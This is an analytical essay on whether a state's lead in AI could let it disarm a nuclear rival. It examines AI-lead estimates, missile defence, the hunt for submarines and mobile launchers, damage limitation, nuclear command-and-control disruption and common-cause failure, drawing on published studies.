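In the past, states usually had time to respond to new weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that long-range missiles, multiple warheads and thermonuclear bombs all threatened to upset deterrence, but each developed slowly enough for rivals to adjust. It contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which the United States acquired fully modern missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets spread out their forces, and Soviet leaders would have had a reason to attack before the Americans were ready.

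A window of vulnerability is a period in which an attacker has a new capability that the victim cannot yet counter. Its length depends on how long the attacker takes to build the capability and how long the victim takes to notice and respond. If the attacker needs four years, and the victim takes one year to notice and five to respond, the window lasts two years. If the victim notices at once and responds within three years, no window opens. A very capable AI could shorten the time the attacker needs, but so could a smaller advance known only to the attacking state.

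The attacker's most important programme, a vast fleet of interceptors, would be the hardest to hide. Pimpale accepts that rivals could hardly mistake it for anything else, and that the Soviet Union responded to American missile defence plans in the 1980s by expanding its stockpile of warheads. He thinks an open build-up might still succeed, because a rival that realised it would lose a nuclear war might give in without fighting. But an open build-up would also give the rival years to work on countermeasures, and he concedes that it is usually easier to preserve the ability to retaliate than to build defences against retaliation.

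A rival might never notice that an attacker had become better at analysing intelligence it already held, but the attacker would still have to destroy the missiles it found. On Pimpale's account, it would also still need interceptors, which the rival could see. A completely hidden window therefore seems possible only where the attacker's existing weapons and defences are already good enough, as they might be against North Korea but not against Russia. The risk of a hidden window may be greater for NC3, because the attacker mostly lacks knowledge of the system and access to it, and a rival cannot tell from satellite images whether the attacker has gained them.

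Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI can cause a war before the rival has one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that states have an incentive to attack a rival if they believe AGI is about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain that much power. But a threatened government might attack before it knows whether they are right.

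### How long AI leads last

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. The lower figure looks optimistic, since he allows three to five years for building the missile defences alone. In either case, the lead would have to last for much of that time, because a rival that caught up after six months could start using the same cheap engineering to protect its own forces.

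Researchers can measure the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap gives a rough idea of the American lead over China in AI, because the best public closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Nobody outside government can measure the AI lead of one military over another.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first public closed model to reach the score of each leading open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading models in the spring.

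| Model | Date of estimate | Ability tested | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | April 2026 | General | about 8 months |

These figures change quickly. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot, a Chinese company, made the model available in October, only one closed model scored higher on a widely used index. Raschka put its lag at 64 days when the company released the weights on November 4, and a month later the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public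 questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

On any of these measures, the lead is much shorter than the two to five years that Pimpale thinks an attacker would need. Pimpale himself put the American lead over China at about seven months, and suspects that leads are short because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. Governments could stop that if they came to see AI as a matter of national security. He also expects a lead to become self-reinforcing once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Both developments are possible, and the second could make even a six-month lead matter a great deal if progress were fast enough. But his scenario depends on a lead several times longer than today's, or on much faster progress than today's.

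Public scores may also understate the lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to a much stronger model than any its rival had seen would have a larger advantage than the published scores show.

### From models to militaries

A gap between models would not translate directly into a gap between armed forces, partly because test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, and none could reliably meet the organisation's standards (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. For this kind of work, a few months' difference in scores may hide a larger difference in usefulness. But even the leading models could not yet do the tireless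 engineering work that Pimpale's argument requires.

A lead in AI also depends on computing power. With far more computers, a state could do much more automated research than a rival whose models are equally good. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This gap is probably better evidence for a lasting American advantage than any comparison of test scores, because data centres are much harder for a rival to acquire than a model, which can be downloaded in an afternoon.

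Pimpale thinks a longer race would favour China, because it has more industrial capacity and an attacker has to turn designs into hardware. He expects Russia's military to avoid foreign AI services for security reasons and to rely on open-weight models several years behind the frontier, but in late 2026 the best open-weight models were months behind. Russia might lack the computers or the skill to make good use of them, but its models would not have to be years behind.

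### Production, testing and countermeasures

Pimpale acknowledges that engineering has bottlenecks that better AI cannot remove, such as waiting for physical experiments. He refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If design takes 70% of a programme's time and experiments take 30%, making design ten times faster makes the whole programme only 2.7 times faster, and even instantaneous design would make it only 3.3 times faster.

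Mass production brings further delays. Much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is tacit, meaning skilled workers have learned it by practice and nobody has written it down. Pimpale regards this as the largest technical uncertainty about missile defence, since designing a cheap interceptor is much easier than making hundreds of thousands of good ones on schedule. The interceptors would also have to improve. He writes that the United States now has 44 for use against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. Engineers would need flight tests to show that a new design did better, and rivals could watch many of those tests.

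Meanwhile, the victim could build more missiles, add decoys or develop weapons to attack the interceptors' satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome will take three years to build. The paper calls this estimate generous and considers three years more than enough time for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project. Pimpale agrees that a larger arsenal would work in the short term. He thinks it would fail later, because the attacker's costs would keep falling and its AI would counter each new measure faster than the victim could devise another. His reply is fair if the countermeasure is an expensive new weapon.

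The argument is less persuasive if the target can respond with simple changes in routine. The peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale considers most feasible depends on mobile launchers being in garrison and most submarines being in port. A worried government could send out many of the launchers and put more of its submarines to sea within days or weeks. This would wear out equipment, tire crews and increase the risk of accidents, but it would not require advanced AI.

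## The view that delay and partial damage would be enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani judge an attack on a nuclear rival by whether it would prevent nearly all retaliation, and Pimpale relies on interceptors to come close to that. Strategists of the damage-limitation school, whose academic advocates include the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, accept a lower standard because they think a country that loses two cities is far better off than one that loses twenty. If they are right, an attack expected to stop most but not all of the retaliation could be worth preparing, and worth threatening. Disrupting NC3 for a few hours might then be useful even though it would not disarm the rival by itself.

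### The case for damage limitation

Damage limitation has long been American government policy, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, although fewer academics support it. Its advocates want the United States to be able to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces for two reasons. If a nuclear war began, every missile the United States destroyed on the ground would be one fewer that could hit an American city. And an opponent who believed the United States could keep its losses down might take American threats more seriously, and so avoid a conflict. This deterrent benefit depends on what the opponent believes, so a state might gain it from a capability that would fail in practice.

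Current proposals use similar language. In *Five pillars for deterring strategic attacks*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Massa and Marine (2025) say the Pentagon should be able to restore deterrence "at the lowest possible level of damage" if an attack occurs. This does not require disarming anyone, but it assumes that the amount of damage matters.

In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. By Pimpale's account, they counted 799 targets, including silos, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers, and assigned 2,890 warheads to them, with more for silos than for softer targets. They concluded that the attack could succeed if Russian forces were at a low level of alert. Pimpale notes that they made several optimistic assumptions, and that Russia's defences were in much worse shape then than they are now. The attack would also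 require over a thousand more warheads than the 1,770 the United States now deploys, unless more accurate missiles made it possible to use fewer on each silo.

The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, describes the policy dispute as partly technical. One camp thinks missiles will keep getting more accurate and sensors more sensitive, so weapons will inevitably become harder to hide and protect. The other thinks sensible investment can keep even a small arsenal safe. The first camp has more reason to think damage limitation is worth pursuing.

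### The reply from mutual assured destruction

Theorists of mutual assured destruction think the number of surviving weapons hardly matters unless an attacker can get it close to zero. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, they assume that a small remnant of the victim's forces is enough to deter an attack.

Whether partial damage would be enough depends heavily on how destruction grows with the number of warheads that get through. Each additional warhead would tend to add less, because the first would presumably hit the largest cities and later ones would hit smaller places or places already in ruins. Suppose that Russia reserved one warhead for each of the 50 largest American cities, and that every surviving warhead reached its target. Cutting the Russian force by 90%, from 1,796 deployed warheads to 180, would not save any of the 50 cities. Cutting it to 20 would save 30 of them. On these assumptions,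 an attacker could destroy 97% of the deployed force without saving any of these cities.

This is a serious problem for the idea that partial success is an easier goal. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, found it compelling that an attack with 300 weapons is extremely different from one with five. That is true, but a first strike that left five weapons out of 300 would have to be more than 98% effective. Against Russia, a strike would have to come close to a splendid first strike before damage limitation began to save large cities. The argument for partial success works better against a state with only a few dozen warheads, where each one destroyed might save a city.

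The critics also doubt that better odds in a war would give a state much more influence in a crisis. The leading deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis thought that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends much more on which side is willing to take the greater risk than on which has more weapons. Advocates of damage limitation can answer that a leader who expects to lose fewer cities will take greater risks. But an opponent that believes this too has a reason to build more weapons or loosen its control over launches, so the critics consider damage limitation dangerous as well as pointless.

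No technical study can settle how much damage is acceptable. Winter-Levy called this a political question and said the answer would depend on the stakes and the leaders' psychology. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments, and states already at war, to be more willing to accept the loss of a city or two.

### What a delay would buy

Each step between warning and launch has to wait for the one before it, so a delay at any step delays the launch. Pimpale guesses that if an attack killed the leaders, handing their authority to a backup commander would add about ten minutes. He thinks that slowing the victim's response is necessary for a first strike but not sufficient, and that it is the part of a first strike that depends least on AI.

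Delay helps an attacker only if the victim would otherwise have launched before the attacking warheads landed, and the United States may not plan to do so. A 1981 presidential directive made it policy not to rely on launching missiles on warning alone, and in 1997 a White House official said the country would confirm detonations before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is very probably still the policy. An attacker might therefore gain very little by disrupting American warning systems, because the United States would have waited anyway. Russia and China both seem to be moving towards launch on warning, so an attacker would gain more by delaying them.

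The forces that an attacker could cut off most easily would be hard to destroy during a delay. Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines, and perhaps to mobile launchers, but would have great difficulty delaying orders to silos, because a state can bury spare cables cheaply. The attacker would already know where the silos are, but would still have to find any submarine it had cut off.

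An attacker trying to limit damage also has a reason to leave the victim's command system working. It expects some of the victim's weapons to survive, so it needs the victim's leaders to be able to order their crews to hold fire. Pimpale concedes that killing the leaders would make an orderly surrender impossible.

### Searching for submarines

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025, Journal of Strategic Studies) concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. To show how large the search problem is, Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines across about 3 million square kilometres of sea. His assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, always detect a target within 10 kilometres, never have a false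 alarm, and face no interference.

Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and searches a band 20 kilometres wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters therefore need 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover the 600,000 square kilometres that contain one target. If the missile submarines stayed still, the Americans would have found all five by then. But a moving submarine may wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The usual formula for a random search gives the chance of finding a particular submarine within *t* days as

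1 − e^(−*t*/63)

This chance approaches 100% without reaching it. Stefanick estimates that it would take about 180 days to reach 95%. Even then, the chance of having found all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

A disruption lasting hours is very short compared with these times. By the same formula, one extra day would give each pair of hunters a 1.6% chance of finding its target. The United States would need about 1,900 attack submarines to have a 95% chance of finding each submarine within a day, and in 2022 it had 50. An attacker would have to do nearly all its searching before the attack, and could use the delay only to destroy submarines it had already found.

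American missile submarines would be even harder to hunt, because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick considers a fleet of underwater drones that take turns following them. If the drones could signal to one another over 10 kilometres, they would have to wait on a grid with 10-kilometre spacing, and covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them. Many more would be under repair or travelling to and from the area. Better batteries would not reduce the 100,000, because that number depends on how far the drones can communicate. Doubling that distance would cut it to 25,000, but Stefanick thinks even a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably reveal the drones.

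AI could help pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, but more computing power cannot supply information the sensors never collected. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound and, at best, a rough idea of its distance. Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Stefanick writes that once false alarms become too dense for a given system, its tracking software can lose the target even with unlimited computing power.

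Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was gradual.

Pimpale agrees that no single sensor will expose submarines throughout the oceans. He proposes combining sonar and underwater drones with satellites that use radar to search for wakes or lasers to search for the submarines themselves. He thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build such a system in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to build new submarines, even with AI doing most of the design work.

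Pimpale and Stefanick disagree sharply about lasers, for example. Pimpale writes that lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down, and that China is working on a system that would reach 500. Stefanick replies that any object 10 metres across would produce a false contact, that decoys would be fairly easy to make, and that lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale answers that the attacker can choose a clear day. If five submarines each had a 50% chance of clear sky, independently of the others, all five would be exposed on about 11 days a year. If the chance were 20%, this would happen about once every nine years. Waiting for good weather might therefore work against a few submarines in one region, but not against a fleet spread over two oceans.

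Pimpale suggests giving drones small nuclear reactors so that they can follow a submarine for longer. But Stefanick thinks the machinery needed to keep such a drone quiet would make it nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine, without the advantages of a crew.

The main disagreement, however, is about whether both sides will improve together. Stefanick expects undersea technology to advance in parallel in the United States, Russia and China, and thinks it is easier to use near one's own coast than across an ocean. For example, *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes China's "Transparent Ocean" network as stretching from the seabed to space. The network may endanger American submarines that enter the western Pacific, but it can also help China protect its own, and American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere.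 Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may well be right about the general trend, but assumes that AI will put one state many years ahead. Since the best Chinese AI models are currently months behind the best American ones, Stefanick's assumption looks closer to the present situation.

### When the United States could find Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have not always been safe. Pimpale describes how the United States tracked Soviet ones during the years that Long and Green studied. In the late 1960s and 1970s, American microphones on the seabed picked up Soviet submarines on their way into the Atlantic, and aircraft and other submarines then narrowed down their positions. The Soviets later acquired longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay closer to home. The United States responded with better intelligence and microphones towed behind ships. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had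 commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

The period matters to advocates of damage limitation because the Americans often avoided the kind of search that Stefanick describes. An attack submarine that waits outside a harbour and follows its target out to sea does not have to find it in 600,000 square kilometres of water. If a state could trail most of an opponent's submarines this way, delaying their orders by an hour or two might give it enough time to sink them.

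The conditions have changed, though. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022, and they were far superior to the Soviet missile submarines. The newest Russian missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American submarines, and he thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage. Russia and China can also place sensors and patrols around their ports to catch submarines waiting there. In 2018 a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that at the start of a crisis the navy could not count on finding even China's missile submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

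### Searching for mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks that satellites can detect. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how radar satellites could be used to track them. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a satellite can observe a given road only while passing overhead.

Pimpale puts the time between satellite passes at about 30 minutes today. At an illustrative speed of 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could drive up to 20 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres when the next satellite arrives. If a satellite passed every minute, that area would shrink to about 1.4 square kilometres. In most published models, Winter-Levy said, the attacker bombards the whole area in which the launcher might be, so a smaller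 area means fewer warheads. Driving faster is therefore a useful defence, since doubling the speed quadruples the area.

In later work that Pimpale and Lalwani both discuss, MacDonald also describes how the hiding side could respond. Crews can use netting and decoys, stay under cover when a satellite is due, or drive through deep valleys, where mountains block the radar's sideways view. During a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites to create gaps in their coverage, although this would be provocative. But crews cannot wait for a gap if there are enough satellites to provide continuous coverage.

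Pimpale thinks that a state could build such a constellation without any lead in AI, and the United States plans the first launches of a vehicle-tracking radar system in 2028. He would add cameras pointed straight down into valleys and lasers that detect exhaust fumes. He accepts that a state could cover its patrol routes within months, but that would confine the launchers to an expensive network of shelters in known places. The United States considered similar shelters for its MX missile in the 1980s and dropped the idea. Pimpale is fairly convincing here, because the launchers might survive but would lose much of the advantage of going anywhere.

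Drones are the best example of how a delay might help an attacker. They could search for mobile launchers in places that satellites cannot see into, but Pimpale admits that they are slow, that an attacker would need dozens of them, and that Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot most of them down. If the launchers lost contact with their commanders for a few hours, some drones might arrive in time. The delay would help only against states with mobile launchers, and would not help against their submarines.

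The debate about mobile missiles predates current AI. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but did not consider their survival guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described a growing American ability to attack nuclear forces even when they move. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) extended the concern to submarines, warning that states could lose the ability to assure a nuclear response. So far, the evidence for this risk is much stronger on land than at sea.

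### Why the average number of survivors misleads

Suppose an attacker has somehow found ten missile submarines with 90 warheads each. It has a 95% chance of neutralizing each submarine, either by sinking it at once or by cutting it off long enough to sink it later, and the ten outcomes are independent. These numbers are only illustrative. On average, 5% of the 900 warheads survive, which is 45, but all 90 warheads on a submarine survive or are lost together.

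| Submarines that survive | Warheads left | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| One | 90 | 32% |
| Two | 180 | 7% |
| Three or more | 270 or more | 1% |

The chance that no submarine survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least 90 warheads survive. The average across all outcomes is 45 warheads, although exactly 45 can never be left. If any submarine survives, the average is about 112.

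The average of 45 out of 900 is especially misleading for an attacker who hopes to lose two cities rather than twenty, because it sounds like a heavy but limited loss. A single surviving submarine could hit 50 cities with one warhead each. The attacker would therefore have a 60% chance of losing no cities to the submarines and a 40% chance of losing all 50. To raise the chance of losing none to 99%, it would need about a 99.9% chance of neutralizing each submarine.

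Ninety warheads is realistic for an American submarine, since Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply an average of 80 to 100, but it is too high for a Russian or British one. Russia has 704 submarine warheads, or about 54 for each of its 13 submarines, and the British submarine on patrol carries about 40. Ten submarines at sea is also slightly more than the normal American level, which Pimpale puts at eight or nine. The 95% figure is generous to the attacker, because Stefanick's hunters needed six months without interference for a 95% chance of just finding each target.

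Smaller loads reduce the damage but not the chance that some warheads survive. Against ten Russian submarines with average loads, the attacker would still face a 40% chance that at least 54 warheads survived. If all 44 of America's long-range interceptors could be fired at those 54, and each had the 55% chance of success that Pimpale cites, they would stop about 24, and about 30 would get through.

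## Would land, sea and air forces be cut off together?

An attack on communications might cut off many forces at once, because one transmitter can serve a whole fleet and one president commands all three legs. An attacker hunting ten submarines, by contrast, has to succeed ten times. Whether a single successful attack on communications would isolate several kinds of forces depends on how many people and how much equipment those forces share, and on how long each can operate without orders.

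### How long each leg can wait

When the Pentagon planned its cuts under New START, it considered whether it still needed all three legs. It kept them because each has its own advantages, according to *Nuclear Weapons and the U.S. Strategic Triad* (2016), a summary by GAO, Congress's auditors. For example, land-based missiles can respond promptly, and submarines are the most likely to survive an attack. The legs also differ in how much they depend on communication with national leaders.

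Silo missiles have the tightest deadline, because a government that wants to be sure of using them must launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that wants the United States to take these missiles off alert, says both superpowers kept some weapons ready to fire within minutes for this reason. But the deadline exists only if warheads are heading for the silos. Otherwise the missiles can wait for months, and an hour without contact does almost no harm.

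Even under attack, missing the launch deadline might matter less than one would expect from the number of missiles lost. William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, objected that the missiles in a launch-under-attack strike would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). He advised the government to cancel the option, but the government kept it.

Much less is public about how Russian and Chinese mobile launchers communicate. A launcher in its garrison needs orders quickly because it is at least as exposed as a missile in a silo, while one that has already left may be able to wait for days. The urgent order is therefore the order to leave, and many Chinese units would also need an order to collect their warheads. An attacker might gain more by blocking these early orders than by blocking the launch order, but a government that feared an attack could give those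 orders days in advance.

Submarines on patrol can wait longest. The Scowcroft Commission, which President Reagan appointed to review American nuclear forces, noted in 1983 that submarines can stay hidden for months, so a president can hold their missiles in reserve (reprinted in part in National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). Under published American policy, a captain who hears nothing has no authority to fire and keeps listening.

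Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, told the Senate that everyday messages reached submerged submarines about as quickly and reliably as they reached silos. Her team of government auditors had found this in test and patrol data, and she rejected the common assumption that submarines are the hardest leg to reach. The finding is old and concerns peacetime, so it does not show how the links would perform in a nuclear war, but it suggests that submarines would not automatically be the first leg to lose contact.

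Bombers need two messages, one to take off and another to attack. Taking off does not commit them to an attack, because a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile. Under the procedure that the United States developed in the Cold War, a crew that never received the second message returned home. Between 1961 and 1968 the United States kept some armed bombers in the air at all times, but it stopped after several accidents, in the last of which a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed at Thule in Greenland. Today's bombers would need time to load their weapons before they could take off.

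| Force | Most urgent order | How long it can wait for a launch order | What happens in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Launch, if warheads are on the way | Minutes under attack, otherwise months | Crews hold fire, though an American airborne command post can launch the missiles itself |
| Mobile missiles | Leave the garrison | Probably days, once dispersed | Crews keep hiding; little is public about their authority to fire |
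| Submarines | Put to sea | Weeks or months on patrol | American crews keep listening; a British commander may eventually open a letter |
| Bombers | Load weapons and take off | Hours in the air, limited by fuel | Crews turn back |

These differences make it hard for one interruption to cut off all three forces. It would have to begin within a particular few minutes to be useful against silos under attack, and then last through a search for submarines that, on Stefanick's figures, could take months.

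### What the legs have in common

All three legs depend on the same warning sensors and the same president. For this reason, *Updating Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the command system to the top of a three-legged stool and argues against the common description of it as a "fourth leg" of the triad.

In the 1980s, some analysts feared that a failure of the command system could disable land, sea and air forces together. *Panic at the Pentagon*, a 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, described a report that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, had written for Congress. Blair had apparently concluded that the system linking the president to all three legs was alarmingly vulnerable to a Soviet attack on the leadership.

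However, the comparison exaggerates the danger, because losing a shared part affects the legs differently. A government that loses its warning sensors can still send orders. It may lose its silo missiles and the bombers on the ground because it does not know that warheads are coming, but it will learn of the attack when they explode, and it will still have its submarines. Killing the president interrupts orders to every leg, but only until a successor takes over, and that delay hardly matters for submarines.

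The links that carry the order are less widely shared. The Congressional Research Service points out that the president's order has to reach bombers in the air, submarines under water and missiles in silos, and no single kind of link suits all of them. Buried cables connect launch crews to silos. Submerged submarines need very low radio frequencies, which penetrate seawater, and bombers use other radio bands and satellites. Hays describes sending messages over several of these routes at once. But the legs share some backups, since some American command aircraft can both relay orders to submarines and launch missiles from silos.

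An attack on leaders or national command posts would affect every leg of the triad, but these are the targets for which the United States has the most backups. Attacking the links to individual forces might isolate those forces more thoroughly, but it would take a separate operation for each leg.

Modernization could change this. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications towards internet-like networks and digital services that it may not have tested under every kind of wartime damage. Hays adds that the new programmes aim for an end-to-end integrated system. Integration should make it easier to reroute messages when one route fails, but it may also put the same software in more places.

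### Retaliation without a fresh order

Governments have long worried that they might be unable to reach their forces, and some have made arrangements for this. The public evidence for these arrangements varies a good deal.

British governments have acknowledged the letters of last resort. A new prime minister writes one for each of the four submarines, and officials destroy the letters unopened when that prime minister leaves office. Accounts usually list four possible instructions: retaliate, hold fire, use your own judgement, or join an allied navy. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary.

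The contents of the letters remain secret. The navy has also not published how a commander would establish that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country, though one popular story has the crew checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. According to the usual accounts, radio silence alone would not be enough, so an attacker who cut off the submarine without destroying London might keep it from firing for longer than one who destroyed the city. But a British government would then still exist and would be trying to restore contact.

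The fullest public account of Russia's Perimeter system is the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but settled on one operated by a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would launch special rockets if the leadership had given permission beforehand, contact with the General Staff had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. In flight, these rockets would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union tested such a rocket in 1984. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

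Experts still disagree about how much of the process is automatic, and nobody outside Russia can confirm that the whole system works today. Cortino and Murphy describe an American system that also sent orders by rocket, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, developed in 1961. These rockets could bypass damaged ground links, so an attacker who had cut the ordinary network would still have to stop them.

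Predelegation gives lower commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their leaders. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower approved it for certain emergencies in the late 1950s, and that his successors kept versions of it. In 1968 President Johnson changed standing instructions that had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or could not be found during an attack.

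The US government keeps secret whether any American commander now has such authority. Hays writes that if the ground command centres fail, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. This leaves open whether the officer could decide to retaliate or could only carry out a decision already made by the president or a successor.

The three arrangements solve different parts of the problem. A commander with predelegated authority still needs a working link to the crews, so predelegation would not help a submarine that could not receive messages. Perimeter provides its own link. The British arrangement needs no link, because the letter, the commander and the missiles are aboard the same submarine, and by most accounts the crew needs no code from shore to fire. If these accounts are right, cutting communications alone cannot disarm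 Britain, even though its nuclear force has only one leg.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose that an attacker has a 95% chance of isolating each of three legs for as long as necessary. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of isolating all three is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86%. The attacker would fail against at least one leg about one time in seven.

The outcomes would probably not be independent, because the legs share leaders, sensors and some links. Each leg has a 5% chance of escaping, so the chance of cutting off all three is between 85% and 95%, however their outcomes are related. It is 85% if no two legs ever escape together, because their chances of escaping then add up to 15%. It is 95% if the legs always escape together or not at all.

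In general, joint success can never be more likely than success against the hardest leg. If attacks on silos, bombers and submarines had a 99%, 95% and 30% chance of success, the chance that all three would succeed would lie between 24% and 30%. Making the attacks on silos and bombers perfect would only bring it to 30%.

A cautious leader might want a 99% chance of isolating all three legs. If the outcomes were independent, that would require a success rate of about 99.7% against each leg, or roughly one failure in 300 attempts. Even if the outcomes were linked in the way that most helped the attacker, it would require 99% against each leg. These figures treat a whole leg as one target. If the attacker had to cut off each submarine separately, as in the earlier example of ten submarines, the requirement for each submarine would be stricter.

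Dependence matters much more when the individual attacks are unreliable.

| Chance against each leg | Lowest possible joint chance | Joint chance if independent | Highest possible joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |

If each leg has a 20% chance of being cut off, a defender who assumes the legs fail independently would put the chance of losing all three at less than 1%, when it could be as high as 20%. If each leg has a 95% chance of being cut off, the same assumption could be off by only about nine percentage points.

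### Common-cause failure

The main reason to doubt that the three forces' communications would fail independently is common-cause failure, a reliability engineering term for when several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant had plenty of emergency generators, but in 2011 a single tsunami flooded most of them because too many were in places the wave could reach. Separate systems can also share a design, a supplier, a maintenance routine or a mistaken assumption.

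Even a small chance of such a failure can account for most of the risk of losing all three legs. An attacker with a 20% chance of disabling each leg has a 0.8% chance of disabling all three if the outcomes are independent. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared fault disables all three together, the joint chance rises to about 11%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared fault. That should worry a defender who may have thought the danger negligible, but it should not encourage the attacker much, because the operation would still fail about nine times in ten.

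American warning systems have suffered from shared faults. Hays describes two that produced false warnings of a Soviet attack: a training tape loaded by mistake in 1979 and a computer chip that failed in 1980. Both incidents put American forces on higher alert, the opposite of what an attacker on NC3 would want. Corrupting the information that all the legs share may therefore make them all readier to fire.

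The usual defence is variety. The United States, for example, wants two independent methods of detection before it treats an attack as real. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) applies a similar lesson from nuclear command to armed forces that may one day consist largely of autonomous systems. He argues that designers should limit how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and avoid giving all the parts the same vulnerability, so that an intruder causes partial damage instead of a total catastrophe.

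Nobody has published an estimate of how likely a common-cause failure is across the legs of the American triad, and the evidence needed to make one is presumably secret. The risk is probably greatest near the top of the system, where the legs share the most.

### The 2010 loss of contact with fifty missiles

In the best-known real failure, on October 23, 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force at the time. The outage lasted 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) and the military news service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* later described it as nearly an hour.

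Five launch control centres were responsible for the 50 missiles. Each centre normally looks after ten, and the centres take turns sending electronic queries about the missiles' condition. That day the queries fell out of sequence. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews found the problem and transferred all 50 missiles to a single centre. Most of the other centres soon rejoined the network.

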